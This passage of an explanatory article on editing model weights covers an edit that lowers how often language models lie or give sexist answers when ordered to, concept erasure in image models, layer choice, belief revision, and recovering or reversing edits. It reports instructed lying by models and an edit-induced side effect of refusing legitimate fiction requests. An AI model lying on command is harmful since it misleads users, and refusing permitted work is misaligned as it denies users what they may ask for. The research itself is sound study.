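Activation steering came closest to the edit overall, with averages of 78.7% and 74.8%. The edit's lead over the best alternative for each model was statistically clear on three of the five models.

The published averages do not match the rows above them. The edit's five results average 87.2% on LIARS' BENCH and 82.8% on AI Liar. The published figures are consistent with using OLMo-2-1B, the version in the study's appendices, instead of OLMo-2-7B. The study's results for the 7B model are also inconsistent. In its tests across model sizes, the honest prompt beats the edit by 9 to 17 points on LIARS' BENCH for OLMo-2 models from 7 to 32 billion parameters, but in the table the edit is 3.4 points ahead on the 7B model. This discrepancy doesn't affect the large gains on Llama and Phi.

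The same procedure reduced sexist answers given under instruction. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues computed a separate edit from 25 questions about gender and tested it on 116 others. Across five models, the share of sexist answers fell on average from 57.9% to 24.3%. Using a system prompt to request fair answers reduced it to 30.2% alone and to 11.9% when combined with the edit.

The honesty edit removes something narrower than dishonesty. Edits computed from requests for fiction and for an honest mistake reduced lying by 22.2 and 18.3 percentage points, respectively, compared with 13.5 for the edit computed from explicit orders to lie. The sexism edit, whose prompts never mention lying, also made Llama more honest. The weights changed by these edits apparently help the model follow orders to say something false or objectionable, whatever the reason for the order. The honesty edit made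 no difference when a situation gave the model an incentive to lie but no order to do so.

As a side effect of the same breadth, four edited models complied less often with legitimate requests for false statements, such as fiction, role-play and hypothetical cases. Compliance on 150 such requests fell by 8 to 29 points, mostly because the edited model corrected the "error" instead of doing what was asked. MMLU accuracy fell by 3.4 points on average and by 8.4 on Llama. IFEval scores fell by 6.2 points on average, with the largest drop, 12.0, on Phi-4-mini.

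In a separate test with seven prompt formats, the edit raised the share of honest answers in multi-turn conversations from 21.4% to 90.3% on Llama but lowered it from 58.4% to 51.3% on Falcon.

The validation also has limits. For each model, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues chose among five sets of prompts and several strengths using one half of each benchmark, then reported results on the other half. This guards against tuning on the test questions, but both halves have the same style of question. They also extended the range of settings after the first test runs. The selection of weights is noisy, since only about half of the selected weights were the same across two separate sets of 25 prompts. Automatic graders scored nearly all the answers, with a small human study as a check. The paper includes no comparison with fine-tuning.

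Like Behavior Editing, the method can change behaviour in either direction. Strengthening the selected weights instead of weakening them raised Llama's rate of lying by about 12 points, though asking it to lie raised the rate more.

Researchers made all these weight edits as tests on openly available models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. The tests provide no evidence that a developer has used such an edit in a deployed model. A developer considering one would have to test it in long conversations and with the product's system prompt, then test again after any later factual edits, since these can change how often a model refuses.

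## Why an exact optimum can miss the intended behaviour

When UCE erased "goat", most of the model's sheep disappeared too. UCE's formula already returns the exact minimum of its objective, so a better solver would not have prevented this. When a closed-form edit goes wrong, the cause is usually how the editor set up the problem. The objective's terms may conflict, its target value may produce the wrong behaviour, the edited layer may be a poor choice, or the editor may not have decided what else should change.

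### Conflicts between erasing and preserving

UCE's objective sums squared errors over all the concepts to erase and preserve, so the optimum will have errors on several of them if that lowers the total. Zhang and colleagues, who developed the double-projection method for erasing concepts, compare this to fitting a straight line, where the line with the smallest total error may not pass through any of the points. They also prove a lower bound on how far a preserved concept moves.

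Take one concept to erase, with embedding c and target value v*. Let W₀ be the original matrix, and let the columns of P be the preserved embeddings. UCE's update is

ΔW = (v* − W₀c) cᵀN⁻¹, with N = ccᵀ + PPᵀ.

The output for any embedding p therefore changes by the same vector, v* − W₀c, multiplied by the number cᵀN⁻¹p. For the erased concept that number is cᵀN⁻¹c. The theorem follows directly: if cᵀN⁻¹p is at least λ times cᵀN⁻¹c for some positive λ, then

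‖ΔW p‖ ≥ λ‖ΔW c‖,

even if p is on the preserve list. The ratio of the two numbers is the coefficient that Hu and colleagues calculated for pairs of names, with N in place of C.

A small example shows the conflict. Suppose W₀ = (1, 0) and the editor wants to change the output for c = (1, 0) from 1 to 0, while keeping the outputs for p = (0.8, 0.6) and q = (0.6, 0.8) at 0.8 and 0.6 respectively. N has rows (2, 0.96) and (0.96, 1). The first bracket in UCE's formula is 0.8pᵀ + 0.6qᵀ = (1, 0.96), and multiplying it by N⁻¹ gives the first edited matrix in the table.

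| Edit | New W | Output for c | Output for p | Output for q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | (1, 0) | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| UCE, list contains p and q | (0.073, 0.890) | 0.07 | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| UCE, list contains p and the coordinate directions at weight 0.1 | (0.193, 0.842) | 0.19 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Double projection, list contains p and q | (1, 0) | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Double projection, list contains only p | (0, 1.333) | 0.00 | 0.80 | 1.07 |

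With p and q on the list, UCE reduces the total squared error from 1 to 0.073, and no other matrix gives a lower error. The erased concept ends up close to its target, but the output for p falls by about a quarter and the output for q rises by about a quarter. For p, the theorem holds with λ = 0.22. As stated, the theorem does not cover q, because cᵀN⁻¹q is negative, but the same calculation shows that the output for q moves 0.17 times as far as the output for c, in the opposite direction.

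The conflict is unavoidable here because three embeddings in two dimensions can't be linearly independent. Embeddings in Stable Diffusion 1.4 have 768 entries, so the erased concept and a short preserve list can be. If they are, some matrix meets every request exactly. But N then has no inverse, so UCE also preserves the coordinate directions, which forces a compromise again. In the third row of the table, the output for p falls to 0.66, although the matrix in the last row satisfies both requests. With a short list, much of the damage to listed concepts may therefore come from the term added to make N invertible.

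### Double projections

Zhang and colleagues' method separates the two demands. The first projection chooses the target. The editor names some "safe" concepts, whose embeddings form the columns of S, and the method finds the combination of them that lies closest to c:

c* = S(SᵀS)⁺Sᵀc,

where ⁺ denotes a generalised inverse. The target value is W₀c*. A closer stand-in generally needs a smaller change to the weights. This step is optional, and an editor can name a single stand-in instead, as in UCE.

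The second projection imposes the strict condition ΔW P = 0. Let the columns of U be perpendicular directions of length one that are orthogonal to every preserved embedding, and let x = Uᵀc be the part of the erased concept that lies along them. If x is not zero, the smallest update that reaches the target is

ΔW = W₀(c* − c) xᵀUᵀ / ‖x‖².

AlphaEdit has a similar constraint, but takes its protected directions from a text sample. Here they come from a list that someone can read.

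In the example, a list containing only p leaves one free direction, (0.6, −0.8). The edit erases c completely and preserves p exactly, but raises the output for q from 0.60 to 1.07, a larger error than UCE made. If the list contains both p and q, no free direction remains and the edit cannot change anything. The method can replace a compromise with an exact guarantee only when the list leaves enough free directions. For a long list, the editor can choose to protect only its k main directions, but this limits how far each listed output can move rather than keeping it fixed, as with AlphaEdit's eigenvalue cut-off.

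Zhang and colleagues tested the method on the ten kinds of object from UCE's original evaluation. They used an image classifier to measure how often each erased object was still recognisable and how much accuracy fell for the other nine. ESD, a fine-tuning method, does not work on Flux.

| Model and method | Erased object still recognised | Loss on the other nine |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, UCE | 7.8% | 6.7 points |
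| Stable Diffusion 1.4, double projection | 0.8% | 2.4 points |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, ESD | 7.2% | 19.5 points |
| Flux, UCE | 23.9% | 2.2 points |
| Flux, double projection | 1.0% | 0.6 points |

(One passage of the paper gives 23.9% as UCE's loss on the other objects in Flux, but that is its score for the erased objects.) The gap was narrower for artistic styles. UCE left 14.5% of the erased styles recognisable and lost 1.1 points on other artists, while double projection left 11.7% recognisable and lost 0.5 points.

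Listed concepts still lose some accuracy, despite the guarantee. In Stable Diffusion, the text encoder adds information about each word's position and neighbours, so the vector that reaches the edited matrix differs from the one on the list. Zhang and colleagues edited the embedding layer in Flux, which comes before both of these steps, and the losses were smaller. Pictures of other objects still changed slightly, perhaps because a prompt also contains words that are not on the list.

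The guarantee covers only the listed embeddings and their linear combinations. After erasing "cassette player" from Flux, Zhang and colleagues checked seven other kinds of object, including elephants and volleyballs. Average recognition fell by 4.4 points with UCE and 0.4 with double projection. The paper describes this test once as going beyond the preserve list and once as though the list included the new objects, so the results may not show how erasure affects unlisted concepts.

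### Target values that produce the wrong behaviour

The weight formula takes the target value as given. If the target is wrong, a closer fit delivers the wrong behaviour more faithfully.

UCE failed to erase golf balls because it matches only last tokens, so it mapped "ball" to "sphere" and left "golf" alone. The edited Stable Diffusion then drew something like a golf sphere, which the classifier recognised as a golf ball 56% of the time (76% on Flux). The same rule left 12% of cassette players recognisable on Stable Diffusion, because most of the meaning is in "cassette". Without these two objects, the average recognition rate for objects UCE erased from Stable Diffusion falls from 7.8% to 1.3%, close to double projection's 0.8%. Most of UCE's apparent weakness at erasing there therefore comes from its target, not its least-squares fit. UCE still loses more on other objects, at 5.0 points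 against double projection's 1.9.

Zhang and colleagues also ran UCE with every token replaced. They report that recognition fell from 12% to 2% and that the loss on other objects fell from 20.8 to 16.2 points. They attribute these figures to golf balls, but the starting values are those for cassette players.

Changing the stand-in can change the outcome even when the solver stays the same. When the double-projection method redirected "church" to "factory" in Flux, the classifier still found a church in 12% of the images. With a combination of "tower" and "factory", it found one in 3%. For the main Stable Diffusion tests, Zhang and colleagues took the stand-ins from ChatGPT's suggestions, which included a cat for an English springer spaniel and a cucumber for a tench, a freshwater fish. A picture of a cucumber counts as a success when the test measures only whether the tench is gone. Neither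 the objective nor the score measures whether a cucumber is an acceptable result for a user who asked for a fish.

In a language model, the search for a target value mainly raises the probability of one answer, which is how an edited model can come to answer "Steve Jobs" when asked when Microsoft was founded. The search also assumes that the model will produce the answer under the same conditions used to fit the value. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026) studies models for which this assumption fails. A masked diffusion model starts with a row of blanks and fills them in over several steps, in an order that depends on its confidence, so it may produce the last word before the first.

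Park and Jo adapted MEMIT to two such models, LLaDA and Dream. To make "Inter Miami" the answer to which club Lionel Messi plays for, the search started with every answer position blank and raised the probability of each token in its place. During generation, however, the model fills one blank and then predicts the other from a half-finished answer, which the search did not include. One-token edits worked about as well as in comparable ordinary language models, but success fell far more sharply as answers grew longer. Including half-finished answers in the search restored much of the lost performance.

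This problem would not have shown up on CounterFact, because 98% of its answers are a single token for LLaDA. Someone who edited the model and tested it only on CounterFact would have seen a high efficacy score and had no reason to question the target.

### Layers chosen by tracing

ROME's formula gives an exact solution for any layer. Researchers normally choose the layer by causal tracing, assuming that a fact is best edited where the model stores it. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested this assumption on 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly. They traced each fact and edited it with ROME at nine layers. They scored each edit by the fraction of the possible increase in the new answer's probability that it achieved.

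In GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13 at layer 6, the layer ROME usually edits, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, while the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%. Both together explained 94.8%.

Edit scores varied little, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. The average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other tested layer except the last. The layer explains a large share of the variance, probably mostly because edits failed at the last layer. But Hase and colleagues also reached their conclusion using measures of generalisation and specificity, and with GPT-2 XL.

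They also tried tasks that seemed more likely to depend on where a fact is stored, such as erasing or strengthening it, and tested MEMIT and two forms of fine-tuning. Across all combinations, tracing explained at most 3.2 percentage points of variance beyond what the choice of layer explained. The link was strongest in a task designed to imitate tracing, in which the edit had to recover the right answer from a noisy version of the subject's name.

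Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override the contributions of several others, so an edit can work at a layer that doesn't store the fact. They did not test this explanation. Tracing measures which internal states carry the information during a normal run, but choosing a layer to edit requires knowing where a change will have the right effect.

Later work mostly supports them, with some qualifications. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), which presents a tool for exploring edits, finds that tracing can identify different layers for the same fact when the wording changes. For the Space Needle's location, tracing identified layer 18 with one prompt and layer 14 with another. For the Eiffel Tower, three prompts gave layers 16, 12 and 20. These are single examples, but they show why tracing one prompt is a poor way to choose one layer.

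*Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (Datta, Liu and Chhabra, 2026) compares editing each fact at its own best layer with editing a whole dataset at one fixed layer, both found by trial, using the corrected version of ROME on three models and five datasets. In most cases the fixed layer did nearly as well. On WikiBio, the hardest dataset, efficacy on GPT-2 XL was 0.89 with each fact's own best layer, 0.83 with the best fixed layer and 0.69 with the layer chosen by tracing. On Gemma 3 12B the figures were 0.93, 0.85 and 0.68.

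Editing a fixed layer works well, but tracing doesn't always identify that layer. Datta and colleagues propose estimating it from gradients on a separate set of edits instead of trying every layer. They judged layers by efficacy, so the ones they chose may not be the best for protecting neighbouring facts.

By contrast, *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) reports that in models that take speech as input, layers and word positions with larger tracing effects also gave better and more specific edits. This does not directly contradict the GPT-J result, because the audio study compared averages for a few configurations, while the GPT-J study tested whether tracing predicts success for individual facts. Averages can help locate a useful region even if they are little guide to a particular fact. Park and Jo likewise found that tracing and editing both favoured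 early to middle layers at the subject's last token, but the best ranges did not match exactly, so they chose their layers by measuring edits.

Tracing is still common. In their 2026 experiments on the text used for C, Kwon and colleagues edited the six consecutive layers with the largest total tracing effect. In Qwen3, the tracing peak moved from layer 8 to layer 14 after instruction tuning, so layers chosen for the base model may not suit the chat version. Trial edits at several layers, when they are feasible, give better evidence of where to edit than a trace does.

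### What else the model should believe

Even if the target, the layer and the preserve list are all sound, the editor still has to decide what the model should say about everything connected to the new fact. In *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) argue that this is the philosophical problem of belief revision, or how a rational person should change their other beliefs on learning something new. They describe twelve open problems, several of which no improvement to the weight formula could solve.

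An edit request may leave several possibilities open. If an edit makes Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau compatriots, both could be American, both Canadian, or both from somewhere else. An edit that moves the British prime minister out of 10 Downing Street doesn't determine the new address. Such questions may not have the single right answer that a benchmark needs.

The right response to an edit also depends on what the model already believes. Two rational people can draw different conclusions from the same evidence if they start with different beliefs. A tester who sees a surprising answer after an edit therefore can't tell whether the model reasoned badly or had unusual background beliefs. Extreme edits make this worse: if the moon were made of cheese, someone would have to decide whether the Apollo missions brought back cheese and called it rock.

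An edit such as "The Space Needle is in London" also comes with no source, evidence or conversation to give it context. A person would want to know whether the tower had moved, whether another tower had the same name, or whether the speaker was joking. An editing method only makes the statement more probable. Hase and colleagues add that developers may want a model to accept their corrections but resist false claims from untrustworthy users, and that editing benchmarks do not distinguish the two cases.

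Many consequences are also a matter of degree. Learning that a newly discovered animal is a vertebrate should change one's estimate of whether it is venomous, but even experts may disagree about how much. A language model can express 80% confidence either by giving an answer a probability of 80% or by writing "I am 80% sure", and an edit that changes the first may leave the second unchanged.

Some of the twelve problems concern whether a model has beliefs to revise. A model trained on text by many authors may imitate different people in different contexts, and it is then unclear whose belief an edit changes. Ordinary training also gives a model little practice in revising beliefs, because the training data is static.

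To measure the failure precisely, Hase and colleagues built an artificial world in which the right answers are known. They generated 204 million tokens of simple sentences from Wikidata, with probabilistic links between facts. For instance, where a person studied affects their likely occupation. They trained a small transformer with 83 million parameters on these sentences and fitted a Bayesian model to the same data. For a person s with possible places of study u, the Bayesian model calculates the probability of an occupation o as

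P(o | s) = Σᵤ P(o | u) P(u | s).

As a made-up example, suppose 60% of graduates of university A become politicians, compared with 10% of graduates of university B. Someone who is 95% likely to have studied at B has a 12.5% chance of being a politician. If new evidence makes A 95% likely instead, the chance should rise to 57.5%. How much the probabilities should change depends on the amount of evidence, so the experimenters gave each edit a weight, such as 1,000 new observations of the same sentence.

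After each edit, the transformer's answers were compared with the Bayesian model's. The transformer got the edited statement right 100% of the time, and its answers about other subjects barely changed. But when the edit should have changed the answer to a connected question about the same subject, the transformer was right only 1% of the time. For example, one edit changed where the writer Grace Stone Coates had studied. Her most likely occupation in the artificial world should then have changed from Hollywood producer to politician, but the transformer did not make that change.

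The model was very small, and Hase and colleagues acknowledge that a larger one might do better. It was also bad at logic before any edit, so we can conclude little about editing from its failure to accept "this sentence is true" after it learned the sentence. The 1% figure is more informative, because the unedited model had learned the original connected facts well. This failure is consistent with the low ripple scores of real language models, but here the right answer comes from a specified probability model.

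This standard also exposes a conflict within ROME. To prevent essence drift, the target search penalises any change in how the model continues "[subject] is a". For a person, the continuation is often an occupation. If a change of university should alter the person's likely occupation, the penalty discourages the correct revision. ROME aims to leave everything outside the request unchanged, whereas a rational believer would also revise beliefs that depend on the edited fact.

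### What an edit leaves in the weights

Someone who deletes information such as a private address wants it gone from the model, but the objective only requires a different output. The information may survive elsewhere in the weights, and the edit itself may leave a recognisable mark.

Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, showed how to recover an edit's new answer from the edited weights alone. They made hundreds of ROME edits to a model, then trained one of its layers to produce the new answer from an edited matrix and a fixed, meaningless input. On edits unseen in training, the method recovered the right answer 99% of the time for GPT-2 XL, 96% for Llama 3 8B and 91% for Qwen2.5 7B. It needed neither the original matrix nor the prompt used for the edit. A separate classifier, choosing among 30 relations, picked the edited one 65% of the time on GPT-2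 XL and 27% on Llama 3.

Youssef and colleagues also reversed edits by removing the largest pieces of the edited matrices' singular value decompositions. This decomposition writes a matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces, ordered by size. ROME's change is rank one and often large, so it tends to appear among the first few pieces. Removing the 11 largest pieces from edited GPT-2 XL matrices returned the model to its original next token for 94% of the edits. The best result was 80% on Llama 3 and 63% on Qwen2.5.

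For deletion, the reversal matters more than the first result. A new answer such as "unknown" reveals nothing private, but if removing part of the matrix brings back the old output, the edit hid the old information instead of destroying it. However, the experiments replaced facts rather than deleting them, and scored only the next token. The original output was often not the fact. Given a prompt about where a band had started, for example, unedited Llama 3 continued with the year 2003. The 94% therefore does not measure how often someone could recover a deleted secret.

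The same reading method recovered the new answer for only 2–3% of AlphaEdit's edits. Youssef and colleagues attribute this to AlphaEdit making the new answer less dominant. Reversal still worked, but removing 475 pieces restored 81% of the original outputs on GPT-2 XL, and removing 2,162 pieces restored 64% on Llama 3.

These traces can help a defender who suspects that someone has planted false information in a model. *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* (2026) describes a version of this defence that undoes chosen edits and keeps the rest. But traces can also defeat the purpose of an edit made for privacy. Sun, Luo and colleagues (2026) found in *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models* that someone with the weights from before and after an edit can often identify its subject.

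### Whether fine-tuning has the same problems

A defender of closed-form edits can reply that none of these problems is unique to them. *Lifelong Knowledge Editing requires Better Regularization* (2025) describes ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit as a kind of two-step fine-tuning, in which gradient descent finds the target and least squares fits the weights to it.

The evidence largely supports this reply. The belief-revision experiment used LoRA fine-tuning with a rank-one update, not a closed-form edit, so its 1% score is direct evidence against fine-tuning. Tracing predicted the best layer no better for fine-tuning than for ROME. ESD's fine-tuning lowered scores on other objects by 19.5 points, far more than UCE's compromise did. Edits that aren't closed-form also leave traces. Youssef and colleagues recovered the new answer from over 99% of edits by MEND, a method that trains a second network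 to predict the weight changes.

Methods can share this problem to different degrees. In Slocum and colleagues' experiments, training on tens of thousands of varied documents made a false fact influence the model's behaviour in tasks where inserting it with AlphaEdit had little effect. The documents spelled out many consequences of the fact, so the editor had specified more of the intended behaviour in advance. This result is weak evidence about fine-tuning on a single sentence.

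The defender's other argument is that a stated objective makes the problems easier to inspect. This argument is strongest for conflicts between terms. Before generating any pictures, an editor can calculate how far the output will move for each listed concept and for any other concept whose embedding is available. A reader can also notice that sheep are missing from the preserve list. Such omissions are much harder to find in a covariance computed from 100,000 keys.

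Fine-tuning also has a written objective, and its training examples may be easier to read than a target value, which is a vector of thousands of numbers. The editor can verify that the new matrix produces this vector, but has to run the model to find out what the vector does. The edit's objective also doesn't compare one layer with another or list the beliefs that ought to change with the edit. The formula's transparency offers little help with these questions, so testing is as necessary as it is after fine-tuning.

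Inspection also requires the request, the preserve list and the original weights. Someone who downloads an edited model usually has only the final weights, and must infer the edit from whatever traces it left.
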